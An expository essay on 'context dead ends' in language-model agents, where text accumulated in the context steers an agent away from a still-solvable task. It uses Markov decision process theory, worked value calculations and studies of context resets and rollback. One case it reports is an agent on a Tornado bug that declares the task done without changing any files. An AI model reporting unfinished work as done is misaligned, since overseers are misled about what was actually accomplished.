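# Dead Ends in a Language-Model Agent's Own Context

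## How a language-model agent works and what a dead end is

A language-model agent is a language model together with a program, called the harness, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. People use these agents to repair software, operate websites and play games. An agent has reached a context dead end when its task is still possible, but the text accumulated in the model's context steers it away from the actions that would work. An agent can also fail because its task has become impossible, for instance after it has deleted the only copy of a file the task needs.

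*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), a study of 4,000 attempts at fixing real software bugs, includes a run that looks very much like a dead end. The agent was SWE-agent, an open-source harness, with a small coding model called Devstral. The model tried to edit a file named utils.py with a tool that replaces a given piece of text with a new one. All 183 of its calls on that file failed, and then the run hit its cost limit (two dollars per task by default).

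A failed swap leaves the file unchanged, so utils.py was as easy to edit after the 183rd attempt as after the first. A new session on the same files would have faced the same job without the earlier failures in its context. The study reports no second session on that task, so it is unknown whether a new session would have finished the job.

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set a small OpenAI model to work on 75 Python bugs and collected 181 failed attempts. They then retried each one with the original files and prompt and no information about the failure, and 29.8% of these retries passed the tests. One of the failures comes close to a controlled experiment. On a bug in Tornado, a Python web framework, the agent's only action was to declare the task done. It had not changed any files, so every retry started from the same files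 that the failed attempt had left. All five retries passed, four with some record of the failure attached and one without.

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, kept the failed run's machine as well. They froze it partway through the run, with its edited files and installed packages, and started a new agent on it with a fresh context. In four cases the new agent succeeded where the first run had failed. This is enough to show that such recoveries happen, but the method solved only 6 out of 25, against 17 for starting over from scratch. The full example, a loop of failed edits followed by a new session that completes the task from the same files, is a composite, with the loop taken from one study and the recovery from two others.

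### The agent loop

Going through a single step helps explain how 183 failures could matter to a program that is free to try something else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents differ mostly in detail.

1. The harness builds the context, which is the text the model gets when it chooses its next action. At the start this holds general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
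2. The model writes either a final answer or an action, such as a command to run or an edit to make.
3. The harness carries out the action in the environment, meaning the files, web pages or machines that the agent works on. The environment returns something: a directory listing, a test result, an error message.
4. The harness appends both texts, the action and the response, to the context and goes back to step 2.

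Codex normally only appends to the prompt, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. It sends the whole history with every request and doesn't rely on the server storing the conversation. The model's parameters don't change during the run, so anything the agent carries from one step to the next is in either the context or the environment. In the utils.py run, the environment did not change while the context filled up with failed edits, and language models tend to continue the patterns they are given.

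The failed edit probably had an ordinary cause. The same study lists three ways this kind of tool fails: the old text does not occur in the file (usually because of formatting or a small difference in wording), it occurs more than once, or the old and new texts are identical. Rereading the file resolves most of these problems. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from developers' sessions with agents, contains a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that also begins with an edit that fails because the old text is missing. The agent reread the file, rewrote the edit to match the actual contents and passed all seven tests. The trouble starts only when one failed edit leads to another just like it.

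Harness builders are familiar with this pattern. When an edit doesn't match the file, the harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) adds a hint to the context telling the model to re-read the file and try again with its current content. It gives at most three hints for the same error. Before the developers added such limits, some reminders fired at every step and the agent got stuck in a loop responding to them. The problem remains relevant with newer models. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) still includes guidance that an agent should change its strategy as soon as an edit fails the same way twice.

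Language models process text as tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for short pieces of text. The context window is the largest number of tokens, counting both input and output, that a model can handle in one call. A single request can set off hundreds of actions, so a long run can fill the window.

Sampling temperature controls how random the model's output is. The model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software then draws a token with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. When $T$ is near zero, the software almost always draws the highest-scoring token, and raising $T$ makes the other tokens more likely. Most agents run at a temperature above zero, so the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on another from the same starting point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*,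 ran one agent eight times on each of 150 programming tasks at a temperature of 0.70. It solved 77 tasks in every run, 28 in none, and 45 in only some. Some of the retries described above may therefore have succeeded because of random variation and not because of the missing history.

When a context grows too long, the harness can replace it with a shorter summary and let the run continue. This is called compaction, and Codex does it automatically once the number of tokens passes a threshold. Notes files, by contrast, sit in the workspace, the part of the environment that holds the agent's work, so they can remain after a particular context is gone. For example, Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation.

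*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that ran unattended for tens of hours. Despite compaction, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The experimenters therefore gave the agents a new session every hour, with a warning five minutes ahead to update their notes, and report that this helped. Replacing the context while leaving the environment unchanged is a context reset. Anthropic's documentation similarly advises users to clear the context after two failed corrections and start again with a better prompt, though it offers this as a rule of thumb, without measurements.

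### Dead ends in planning and reinforcement learning

The idea of a dead end is older than language-model agents and comes from automated planning and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Both fields usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on what happened earlier. Some states are goals, and reaching one completes the task. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

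The standard planning model for such tasks, the stochastic shortest path problem, looks for the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. It assumes that some policy reaches a goal with certainty from every state, which rules out dead ends from the start. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, dropped that assumption. Write $P^{\pi}(s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ ever reaches a goal from state $s$, and $P^*(s)$ for the highest such probability that any policy achieves. A dead end is a state with

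$$P^*(s) = \max_{\pi} P^{\pi}(s) = 0.$$

A careful planner can sometimes avoid dead ends altogether. The problem is harder when dead ends are unavoidable, meaning that every policy has some chance of reaching one. A process stuck in a dead end keeps incurring costs and never reaches the goal, so every policy may have an infinite expected cost. The planner then can't use expected cost to tell a good policy from a bad one.

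Kolobov and colleagues offer two ways to handle dead ends. When the loss from failure is limited, the planner can assign it a finite penalty. Their example is a traveller who remembers a concert in another city that same day and can either hire a business jet or risk a cheap connecting flight. The cheap flight is the sensible choice because a traveller who misses the concert loses only the price of the ticket. When no finite penalty is adequate, as on an ascent of Everest, the planner should first maximise the probability of reaching the goal and then compare costs only among the policies that tie for the highest probability.

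The finite penalty has a catch. Suppose that the penalty is $D$, and that a state offers one action, which costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and reaches the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of going on is

$$\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D = D + \varepsilon,$$

which is more than the cost of being in a dead end already, although the goal is still within reach. A larger $D$ does not help. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the planner pay $D$ and give up as soon as the expected cost of continuing reaches $D$. For an agent on a budget this is a useful reminder that "not worth continuing" and "impossible" are separate verdicts.

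In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied records of patients with sepsis in intensive care. They define a dead end as a condition from which the patient will die with probability 1, whatever treatments follow. In a rescue state, some choice of treatments leads to recovery with probability 1. Unlike a dead end, a rescue state is not permanent, because a wrong treatment can take the patient out of it.

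A dead end also doesn't have to look like one. In a small navigation task that Fatemi and colleagues built to test their method, a simulated agent that has entered a dead end may wander for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate". During that time it must keep choosing actions, though none of them can change the result.

In general, "the goal is out of reach" is a weaker condition than "the bad outcome is certain", because a process might go on forever without reaching either. The two conditions are equivalent for agents with a limited budget, because every run ends and ending without success is the bad outcome.

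### One policy or every policy

Both of these definitions cover every possible course of action. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) also gives a narrower definition, in which a state is a dead end *for a policy* $\pi$ if that policy has no chance of reaching the goal from there, so $P^{\pi}(s) = 0$. If this holds for every policy, the state is a dead end without qualification. Otsubo calls any state from which at least one policy never reaches the goal an "attention state".

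In a programming task, every unsolved state is an attention state, meaning a dead end for at least one policy, because a policy that keeps listing the same folder forever will never fix anything. The label is therefore not very informative, and we need to know whether the state is a dead end for the policy that is actually running.

Otsubo's policies may depend on the entire history as well as the present state, so they describe an agent reasonably well. An agent with 183 failed edits in its context follows a different policy with respect to utils.py than the same agent does with a fresh context. One can also count the context as part of the state and speak of a joint state of agent and environment. The definition requires a success probability of zero, but at a temperature above zero even a badly stuck model has a tiny chance of writing the right edit next. For real agents, the condition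 therefore has to be a success probability near zero within the remaining budget.

Shen and colleagues measure roughly this quantity. They define an agent as a model with its harness, sampled at a temperature above zero, and estimate the probability that it succeeds if it resumes from a given point in its history with its remaining steps. Their "point of no return" is the earliest step from which the upper confidence bound on that probability stays below 0.15. They stress that the measure depends by design on the agent and the number of steps left. An agent past this point is unlikely to succeed with that history and that many steps, but a different agent might finish the task quickly from the same files.

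Studies that work from logs have less evidence, because each log records a single run of one policy. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents, of which 1,184 had failed, and marked the step after which each failed run had become "unrecoverable". Half of the failed runs had reached that point by about step 12. As Zhao and colleagues say, the word means only that they saw no recovery afterwards. It does not mean that recovery was impossible or that the files were beyond repair.

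The utils.py run was a dead end in Otsubo's narrower sense, or close to one, because the policy that was running made 183 attempts without progress. It was not a dead end for every policy. The bug came from a collection of real issues that people had checked and that had working fixes, and the failed edits did not prevent the fix from being applied. It is unclear whether the same agent would have found the fix with a fresh context, since the Tornado case settles that question only for Tornado. An agent can get stuck like this in four main ways while its environment is still sound: it can fall into a repetition loop, hold on to a false belief that its context reinforces, work from a summary that has lost or distorted what it needs, or make increasingly poor use of a context that has grown too long.

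## Counting the agent's context as part of the state

If the agent's chances fell during the utils.py run, nothing in the files would show it, so a description of the state has to include the agent as well. The joint state is the pair $(e, m)$, where $e$ is the state of the environment and $m$ is the state of the agent, which is mostly the text in its context.

One turn of the agent loop updates both halves. The model picks an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid m)$, which depends on $m$ alone because the model has no other access to the environment. The environment moves to a new state $e'$ with probability $T(e' \mid e, a)$ and returns an observation $o$, such as an error message, with probability $Z(o \mid a, e')$. The harness then computes the new agent state $m' = u(m, a, o)$, usually by appending the action and the observation to the history. The probability of going from one joint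 state to another is

$$P(e', m' \mid e, m) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid m)\, T(e' \mid e, a) \sum_{o:\; u(m,a,o)=m'} Z(o \mid a, e').$$

The right-hand side does not depend on how the run arrived at $(e, m)$, so the joint states form a Markov chain. The choice of model, temperature and harness fixes $\pi$ and $u$, which leaves no decisions open. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) gives the standard result that a fixed policy turns a Markov decision process into a Markov process. For a language-model agent, the environment states alone would not form a Markov chain, because two runs with identical files can differ in what they are likely to do next.

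### Where the idea comes from

Planning researchers have long used this construction for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent's observations need not reveal the full state of the environment. One kind of policy for a POMDP is a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed set of nodes. Each node prescribes an action, and the resulting observation determines the next node. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) treats the nodes as the possible configurations of a finite internal memory. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) uses the name "global Markov chain" for the process over pairs of environment state and node, and *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) gives the formula above for controllers with one action per node.

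To evaluate a controller, one solves a system of linear equations. *Sparse Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2012) specifies one equation for each pair of node and state. The same state can therefore have different values at different nodes. For example, a robot in a corridor cannot tell where it is, and its charger is at the right-hand end. Its controller has two nodes, "go left" and "go right", and switches from left to right when the bumper reports a wall. If the bumper is broken, a robot in the middle of the corridor is certain to reach the charger if it starts in "go right" but never will if it starts in "go left".

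*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) criticizes reinforcement learning for modeling the environment in detail and largely ignoring the agent. It describes a bounded agent by a finite set of agent states, a starting state, a policy and an update function. A language-model agent fits this description quite well, with the fresh context as its starting state.

The classical alternative is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible environment states. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) point out that maintaining a belief state requires perfect knowledge of how the system behaves, and they study agents that update a simpler state of their own. More history would never make an ideal agent with correct beliefs worse off on average, because it could ignore whatever did not help. Language models have no such guarantee,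 which makes context dead ends possible.

Recent papers on language-model agents separate the agent from its environment in different ways. *When Agents Fail* (2026) separates the memory kept by the harness from the state of the external environment, much as the pair $(e, m)$ does. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats the conversation history as the state. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which describes a family of language models, treats the content of the context window as the state and the harness as part of the environment. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, defines recovery as a return to an earlier state of the environment, including both its visible and hidden parts.

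These choices suit those papers, but the last three don't work here. Identifying a context dead end requires replacing $m$ while holding $e$ fixed, so the description must include both and keep them separate. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, divide the state more finely, into six components that include versions of the work, retained claims and execution history. They allow the components to be inconsistent with each other, for example when a memory describes an older version of a file.

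### Two values and three kinds of failure

Let $V_b(e, m)$ be the probability that the agent reaches the goal within $b$ more steps, starting from $(e, m)$. This is the continuation value. It equals 1 if $e$ is already a goal and 0 if $e$ is not a goal and no steps are left. Otherwise

$$V_b(e, m) = \sum_{e',\, m'} P(e', m' \mid e, m)\, V_{b-1}(e', m').$$

The fresh-context value is $V_b(e, m_0)$, where $m_0$ is the context that the harness would build for a new session on the same task. The new session starts with the current environment and remaining budget, because a full budget might make it look better merely by giving it more time.

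*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar quantity, the performance of an agent in an environment after a given history. If the reward is 1 for finishing within the budget and 0 otherwise, this quantity becomes a continuation value. But the paper's environment is a function of the history, so the history has to represent both the files and the context, and one cannot replace the context while keeping the files the same.

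When an agent's continuation value is near zero, we can distinguish three cases by its fresh-context value and $P^*(e)$, the highest success probability any policy could achieve from $e$.

| Case | Present context, $V_b(e,m)$ | Fresh context, $V_b(e,m_0)$ | Best possible policy, $P^*(e)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent too weak | near 0 | near 0 | above 0 |
| Context dead end | near 0 | clearly above 0 | above 0 |

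An environment dead end is a stricter condition than irreversible damage. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, defines "absorption" as entering a state from which no sequence of permitted actions leads back to the starting conditions. One of its examples is an object that has fallen to the floor, out of a robot's reach. An agent that has sent an email cannot unsend it either, but it may still finish its task.

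In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a fast "decision model" that scores the available actions without writing out any reasoning, on 100 text-based cooking games with a limit of 100 actions each. Jev won 54 games, ran out of steps in 43 and lost 3 by taking an irreversible action, such as destroying a required ingredient, that left it in an environment dead end. When a language model took over briefly each time Jev repeated itself, the pair won 83 games, ran out of steps in only 2 and lost 11 through irreversible actions. Many of the 43 stalled games were therefore probably still winnable. But because the help came from a different model, we cannot tell whether Jev's context was to blame or Jev was simply too weak.

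An agent is "too weak" here if it would fail from every context the harness could build from the present environment without outside help. The definition excludes other contexts because almost any agent succeeds with the finished solution pasted into its context. It is still awkward to classify an agent that fails from a fresh context but would have succeeded if it had kept one fact that it can no longer look up.

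### A worked example

Take an agent whose context is either clean or stuck, in an environment that does not change until the task is done. From a clean context, each step completes the task with probability 0.10, leaves the agent stuck with probability 0.05 and otherwise changes nothing. The numbers are invented. Write $c$ and $s$ for the continuation values of a clean and a stuck context when time is unlimited. If stuck is permanent, then $s = 0$ and

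$$c = 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0 + 0.85\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{0.10}{0.15} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

A stuck agent has a continuation value of 0 and a fresh-context value of 2/3, so it is a clear case of a context dead end. A third of all runs end this way, although the task always remains solvable.

Now let the harness clear the context of a stuck agent, which takes one step. The stuck state then leads back to the clean one, so $s = c$ and

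$$c = 0.10 + 0.05\,c + 0.85\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = 1.$$

Both values are now 1. A harness that cleared a stuck context only occasionally would give the same result, provided that time is unlimited. With a certain reset the agent needs 10.5 steps on average from a clean context and 11.5 from a stuck one. A limited budget lowers the values:

| Steps left | Clean, no reset | Clean, with reset | Stuck, with reset |
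|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Being stuck is hardly a problem when the agent has 20 steps left and a harness that resets its context. The same context is a dead end under one harness and a short delay under another, because the harness is part of the agent whose value we are computing. Whether the agent should get credit for such a rescue when it is scored is a separate question. The example also assumes that the agent learns nothing from a failed step. If failed attempts had raised its chance of success per step from 0.10 to 0.20, clearing the context would erase that gain.

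*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to recorded runs. It groups the steps of many runs under labels such as "plan" or "tool result" and counts how often one label follows another. It adds two absorbing states, success and failure, which a run never leaves. If $Q$ is the matrix of transition probabilities among the other states, then $N = (I - Q)^{-1}$ gives the expected number of visits to each of those states before the run ends. In the example without resets, $Q$ is the single number 0.85, so the agent spends an average of $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ steps in the clean state. Multiplying this by 0.10 again gives 2/3.

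In seven controlled tests, the fitted chains predicted the share of held-out runs that would succeed by any given step to within 0.053. They are less suitable here because a chain with one failure state does not distinguish an agent that has deleted its only copy of a file from one that keeps repeating the same steps. The labels are also much coarser than a joint state, and the method includes a statistical test for whether earlier steps still matter once the current label is known.

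### Why "near zero" and not zero

A stuck agent's value is rarely exactly zero, because sampling leaves it a tiny chance of success. Suppose the stuck agent in the example succeeds with probability 0.001 at each step. With unlimited time, it is certain to succeed, so the definition would no longer identify a dead end. With 50 steps left, its chance of success is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 0.05, compared with roughly two thirds from a clean context. With 5,000 steps left, its chance is above 0.99.

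Whether a state counts as a context dead end therefore always depends on a budget and a threshold. Shen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.15, while *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) used 0.10 for a simulated robot. A state with a value of 0.12 would count as lost at 0.15 but recoverable at 0.10, and I see no principled reason to prefer either number.

### A trap made of many states

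Most harnesses append text at every turn, so $m$ does not take the same value twice, at least until the harness shortens the history. The agent is therefore in a different joint state after the fortieth failed edit than after the thirty-ninth, and no single state traps it. The trap is a set of joint states, none of them a goal, that the agent has almost no chance of leaving for a better state within its budget.

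A program that looks for such a trap must ignore the parts of the state that change even in a loop, such as the history and the step number. LoopRoute, the system by Yu and colleagues that called in a language model when Jev repeated itself, leaves both out. At each step it computes a "state key" from selected public fields, such as the agent's location, its inventory and the actions now available, and it counts how often Jev has taken each action under each key. When Jev proposes an action that it has already taken twice under the same key, LoopRoute discards the proposal and lets a language model choose up to two actions before returning control to Jev.

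One household task was to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. At step 27, LoopRoute blocked Jev's third attempt to examine the closed microwave. The language model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. On its own, Jev had not finished the task when it reached the limit of 100 steps.

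Two moments with the same key can have different joint states, because the key covers only some observed fields. A repeated key also doesn't prove that the agent is trapped. Jev repeated itself in 44 of 134 household tasks and still completed 14 of those 44. Dropping the history from the state makes loops visible, but it also discards text that may determine whether the agent gets out of them.

### What belongs in the agent's state

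A joint state must contain enough information that if two runs have the same $e$ and the same $m$, everything that follows has the same probabilities in both. So $m$ must include the content of the context window and the harness's counters. In LoopRoute, for example, two runs could have the same kitchen and the same history of actions, but if the language model has one action left in one run and none in the other, different models choose the next action in the two runs.

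The harness's record of whether the run is over belongs in $m$ too. In the Tornado case, the agent's continuation value dropped to zero when it declared the task done, even though the environment did not change.

In reinforcement learning, data of this sort is called "algorithmic state." *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) divides the agent's state into a representation of its current situation, what it has learned about the environment, and algorithmic state, which it stores only for its own later computations. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) gives readings of an internal clock and internally generated random numbers as examples of algorithmic state.

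A random number that the agent has already drawn and stored is part of $m$, but the seed that determines all its future draws is better left out. If $m$ included the seed and the environment were deterministic, the outcome of every run would be fixed in advance and every value would be 0 or 1. Averaging over the seed gives the probabilities that the definition requires.

The state also does not need to include the model's weights. In their work on bounded agents, Abel and colleagues include parameters and weights in the agent's state, which is necessary for agents that learn. A language model's weights do not change during a run, so here they are part of the fixed policy $\pi$.

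Notes on disk are hard to classify. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, treats an agent's memory as information that developers have moved out of the prompt into a persistent store, which suggests that notes belong to the agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, likewise makes the harness responsible for preserving state and work products. But the agent opens and edits a notes file with the same tools as any other file, so notes stay in the workspace here, and therefore in $e$.

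This choice can change the diagnosis. Suppose a notes file contains the false claim that the tests cannot run on this machine. In a new session, the agent loads the file, skips the tests and fails again. Both values are near zero, so by the table above the agent counts as too weak, even though deleting one line would fix the problem. A researcher who counted the notes as part of $m$, and wiped them at each reset, would find a context dead end in the same run. Researchers who report such a diagnosis should therefore state which files survived the reset.

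### An agent with no memory

Rogers and colleagues studied OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. The model receives only the current camera frame and the instruction, so the simulator's state determines what the model does, apart from sampling randomness. Its $m$ is always $m_0$, so the two values are equal in every state and no context dead end can exist.

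The robot still gets stuck, so an agent's context is not always the cause when it repeats a useless action. In the task of putting two moka pots on a stove, which the robot completed in 12% of its runs, the arm often came to rest almost motionless beside a pot. In another run, the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207. Restarting the program would not have helped, because the camera would have shown the same microwave and the model would have produced the same movement. Sampling the model's actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one occasionally helped.

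To estimate how recoverable a state was, Rogers and colleagues restored it in the simulator and ran four sampled continuations. They note that this measures whether this policy could recover, not whether recovery was physically possible, so a low estimate could mean a weak agent or an environment dead end. Both values need the same step budget because 0.2% of continuations succeeded with fewer than 100 steps left, compared with 18–23% with 200 steps left, whatever the state of the simulator.

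Removing the agent's memory would be a poor way to fix context dead ends. Yu and colleagues also ran Jev on the household tasks with only the goal and the current observation, and it completed 14 of 134. It completed 104 with a fuller input that included its history and a table of confirmed facts.

### Can the agent's side always be rolled back?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide the state in nearly the same way, into a "world state" and an "epistemic state" that holds the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. They describe the epistemic state as "always rollbackable via context truncation". Actions in the world, however, range from those that change nothing, through those the agent can undo or at least compensate for, to those that are irreversible. They conclude that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits how flexible it can be, and that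 its context never does.

In their setting, a user changes the request halfway through, for instance from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal. Their algorithm finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and is not exactly reversible. It undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, cuts the context back to just before that action, and plans again. They did 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 across all the methods they compared. The algorithm scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 actions per run, while starting over completely scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41.

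A harness can delete any part of a context, so "always rollbackable" is correct as a claim about text. But truncation doesn't always help the agent. It produces the joint state $(e, m_k)$, which combines the current environment with the context as it was after step $k$, and the value of that state can be higher or lower than the value of carrying on. The argument also needs the premise, stated only in an appendix of *Revisable by Design*, that the model can work out again what it needs from the remaining context. This is reasonable for a chain of reasoning or a directory listing, but it fails when the deleted text held the only record of something that no tool can retrieve again.

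The experiments barely test this premise. In the scenarios, the first action without an exact inverse comes at step 9 and the user's change arrives immediately after it, so the algorithm typically removes about one action and keeps the eight steps before it. Starting over removes everything and scored just as well, but the early steps were mostly searches and drafts with simulated tools, which the agent could simply repeat.

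Zhai and colleagues also leave the tokens and time already spent out of the state, arguing that they can't be recovered and play no part in the decision to roll back. But spent tokens and time matter a great deal for the continuation value. In the worked example, a reset is worth 0.59 to a stuck agent with ten steps left and nothing to an agent with one step left. In one of Zhai and colleagues' barbecue runs, the agent that started over ran out of steps before finishing and scored 1.67, while the one that rolled back scored 3.00.

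In their system, a message from the user triggers the rollback, and an agent that is repeating itself may never get one. The failed edits to utils.py could have been undone without penalty under their scheme, but nothing in that run would have triggered the rollback.

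## How to tell whether the context or the environment is at fault

After a failed run, a researcher can look for the fault by changing one half of the joint state and leaving the other half alone. The environment can stay as the failed run left it or go back to its original state $e_0$, and the old context can stay or go. That makes four cells:

| | Keep the context | Clear the context |
|---|---|---|
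| **Keep the environment** | Continue, $V(e, m)$ | Context reset, $V(e, m_0)$ |
| **Restore the environment** | Old context on restored files, $V(e_0, m)$ | Full restart, $V(e_0, m_0)$ |

The agent runs many times from each cell, always with the same number of steps left. The top row holds the continuation value and the fresh-context value, which are enough to identify a context dead end. The bottom row shows what the environment contributes.

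| Continue | Context reset | Old context, restored files | Full restart | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | low | high | The context is at fault |
| low | low | high | high | The environment is at fault |
| low | low | low | high | Each half alone is enough to stop the agent |
| low | high | high | high | The two halves contradict each other |
| low | low | low | low | The task is too hard for this agent, or too few steps remain |
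| high | high | high | high | The failed run was bad luck |

An agent's context can contradict its files. For example, an agent might delete a helper function but keep calling it because its context still contains an old listing of the file. Clearing the context would help because the agent would read the file again, but restoring the file would also help because the old listing would then be correct. This is still a context dead end as defined here, because an agent with a fresh context would succeed with the files as they are.

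Many studies only compare continuing with a full restart. The difference between those two cells is a sum:

$$V(e_0,m_0)-V(e,m)=\underbrace{\big[V(e,m_0)-V(e,m)\big]}_{\text{clearing the context}}+\underbrace{\big[V(e_0,m_0)-V(e,m_0)\big]}_{\text{restoring the environment}}$$

Measuring only the left-hand side does not show how much each half contributed, unless the run left its environment unchanged. In that case $e = e_0$, the last bracket is zero, and a full restart is the same as a context reset. One example is the Tornado run in which the agent declared itself done without changing a file. Web search is another, because, as *CompAct-Bench* (2026) points out, the open web keeps no task-specific state and everything the agent has learned is in its history.

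Clearing the context has to mean deleting the history, rather than telling the model to start afresh. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested conversations in which a user had pressed a false claim. Deleting the history restored normal behaviour in all 14 pairs of model and dataset, while an ordinary instruction to start afresh did so in 2.

### Where a failed run loses its chance

Shen and colleagues measured the continuation value at many points along the same failed run. Their agent ran the model Qwen3.6-27B in mini-swe-agent, a small open-source harness, with a limit of 100 steps. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that decide whether a fix works. Of the 150 tasks they sampled, they studied failures on only the 21 that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight runs. They excluded tasks that the agent never solved because a failed run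 on such a task has no chance of success to lose.

1. They re-executed the recorded commands of a run in a fresh container and compared every output, and the set of changed files, with the recording. They dropped the run if anything differed. Of 94 runs, 70 passed this check.
2. They saved the machine at every fifth step up to step 50 and at every tenth step after that.
3. At each saved step they gave the agent the recorded messages up to that point and let it continue, eight separate times, with the steps it had left.
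4. Where the success rate fell sharply between two saved steps, they tested the steps in between. They then aimed for 32 continuations on either side of the largest drop.
5. From the first saved step without any success, they added continuations until they could certify a point of no return.

The resulting curve took 331 continuations per run on average, or 15,576 for the 47 failed runs in the study. Certification uses a standard confidence bound. If none of $n$ continuations succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is

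$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.645.$$

If none of the 24 continuations that Shen and colleagues used succeeds, the bound is 0.10, below their limit of 0.15. One success raises it to 0.17, and the step does not qualify. All 47 runs had a certified point of no return.

The decisive step, where the chance of success fell the most, usually came early. Its median position was 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the first edit. In 81% of cases it was a read, such as opening a file or searching the code, which is only slightly more than the 75% of all the agent's steps that were reads. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

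The exact position of the decisive step is uncertain. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent lost its chance of success gradually, and when Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their procedure, it found the right step only 28% of the time. The point of no return is more reliable because it is based on a bound and doesn't require picking the largest of several similar drops.

A drop in the success rate before the agent's first edit suggests that the context is at fault, because reading and searching files doesn't change them. In one run on a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, the agent was looking at the right class at step 5, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it searched for a different class, having decided that the bug must be there, and none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The first edit was still 17 steps away, so the files were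 the same before and after the drop, but the context now contained a wrong diagnosis.

Shen and colleagues also estimated the gain from restarting at the first step where a fresh start with the remaining steps was worth at least 0.10 more than continuing. On the affected tasks, this raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, assuming the harness never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. They then ran 240 real restarts, eight for each of 30 failed runs. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. The curves had predicted 45%, and some shortfall was likely because the method picks the steps where a restart happens to look best.

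Each of these restarts replaced the context and also returned the files to their original state. The gain is therefore the left-hand side of the equation above, and doesn't show by itself that the context was at fault. But the real restarts came after step 7 on average, and none of the 47 runs edited the repository before step 13, so many of the restarts, probably most, had no edits to undo.

The individual runs support this reading. In 21 of the 47 runs, the point of no return came after the start but before the first edit to the repository. In 15 of those 21, the agent had begun with a chance of success above 0.15 and had at least 70 steps left, whereas a typical run took 58. Those 15 runs were probably context dead ends, because a new session would have found the original repository, apart from any scratch files, and would usually have had time to finish.

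Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for these measurements. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps the models marked, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The two newest models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. A human annotator avoided most of these false alarms but was not much better at finding where the chance of success fell. It did not fall at five of the ten steps that the annotator marked and the study measured.

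### Giving the failed run's files to another agent

Other researchers hand the environment of an earlier run to a new agent and vary how much of the history it sees. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by Letta, a company that builds agents, describes an early experiment of this kind. A weak model, gpt-4o-mini, first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. Letta kept the failed runs and gave other models the machine as each run had left it, either alone, with a summary of the earlier actions, or with the full action history.

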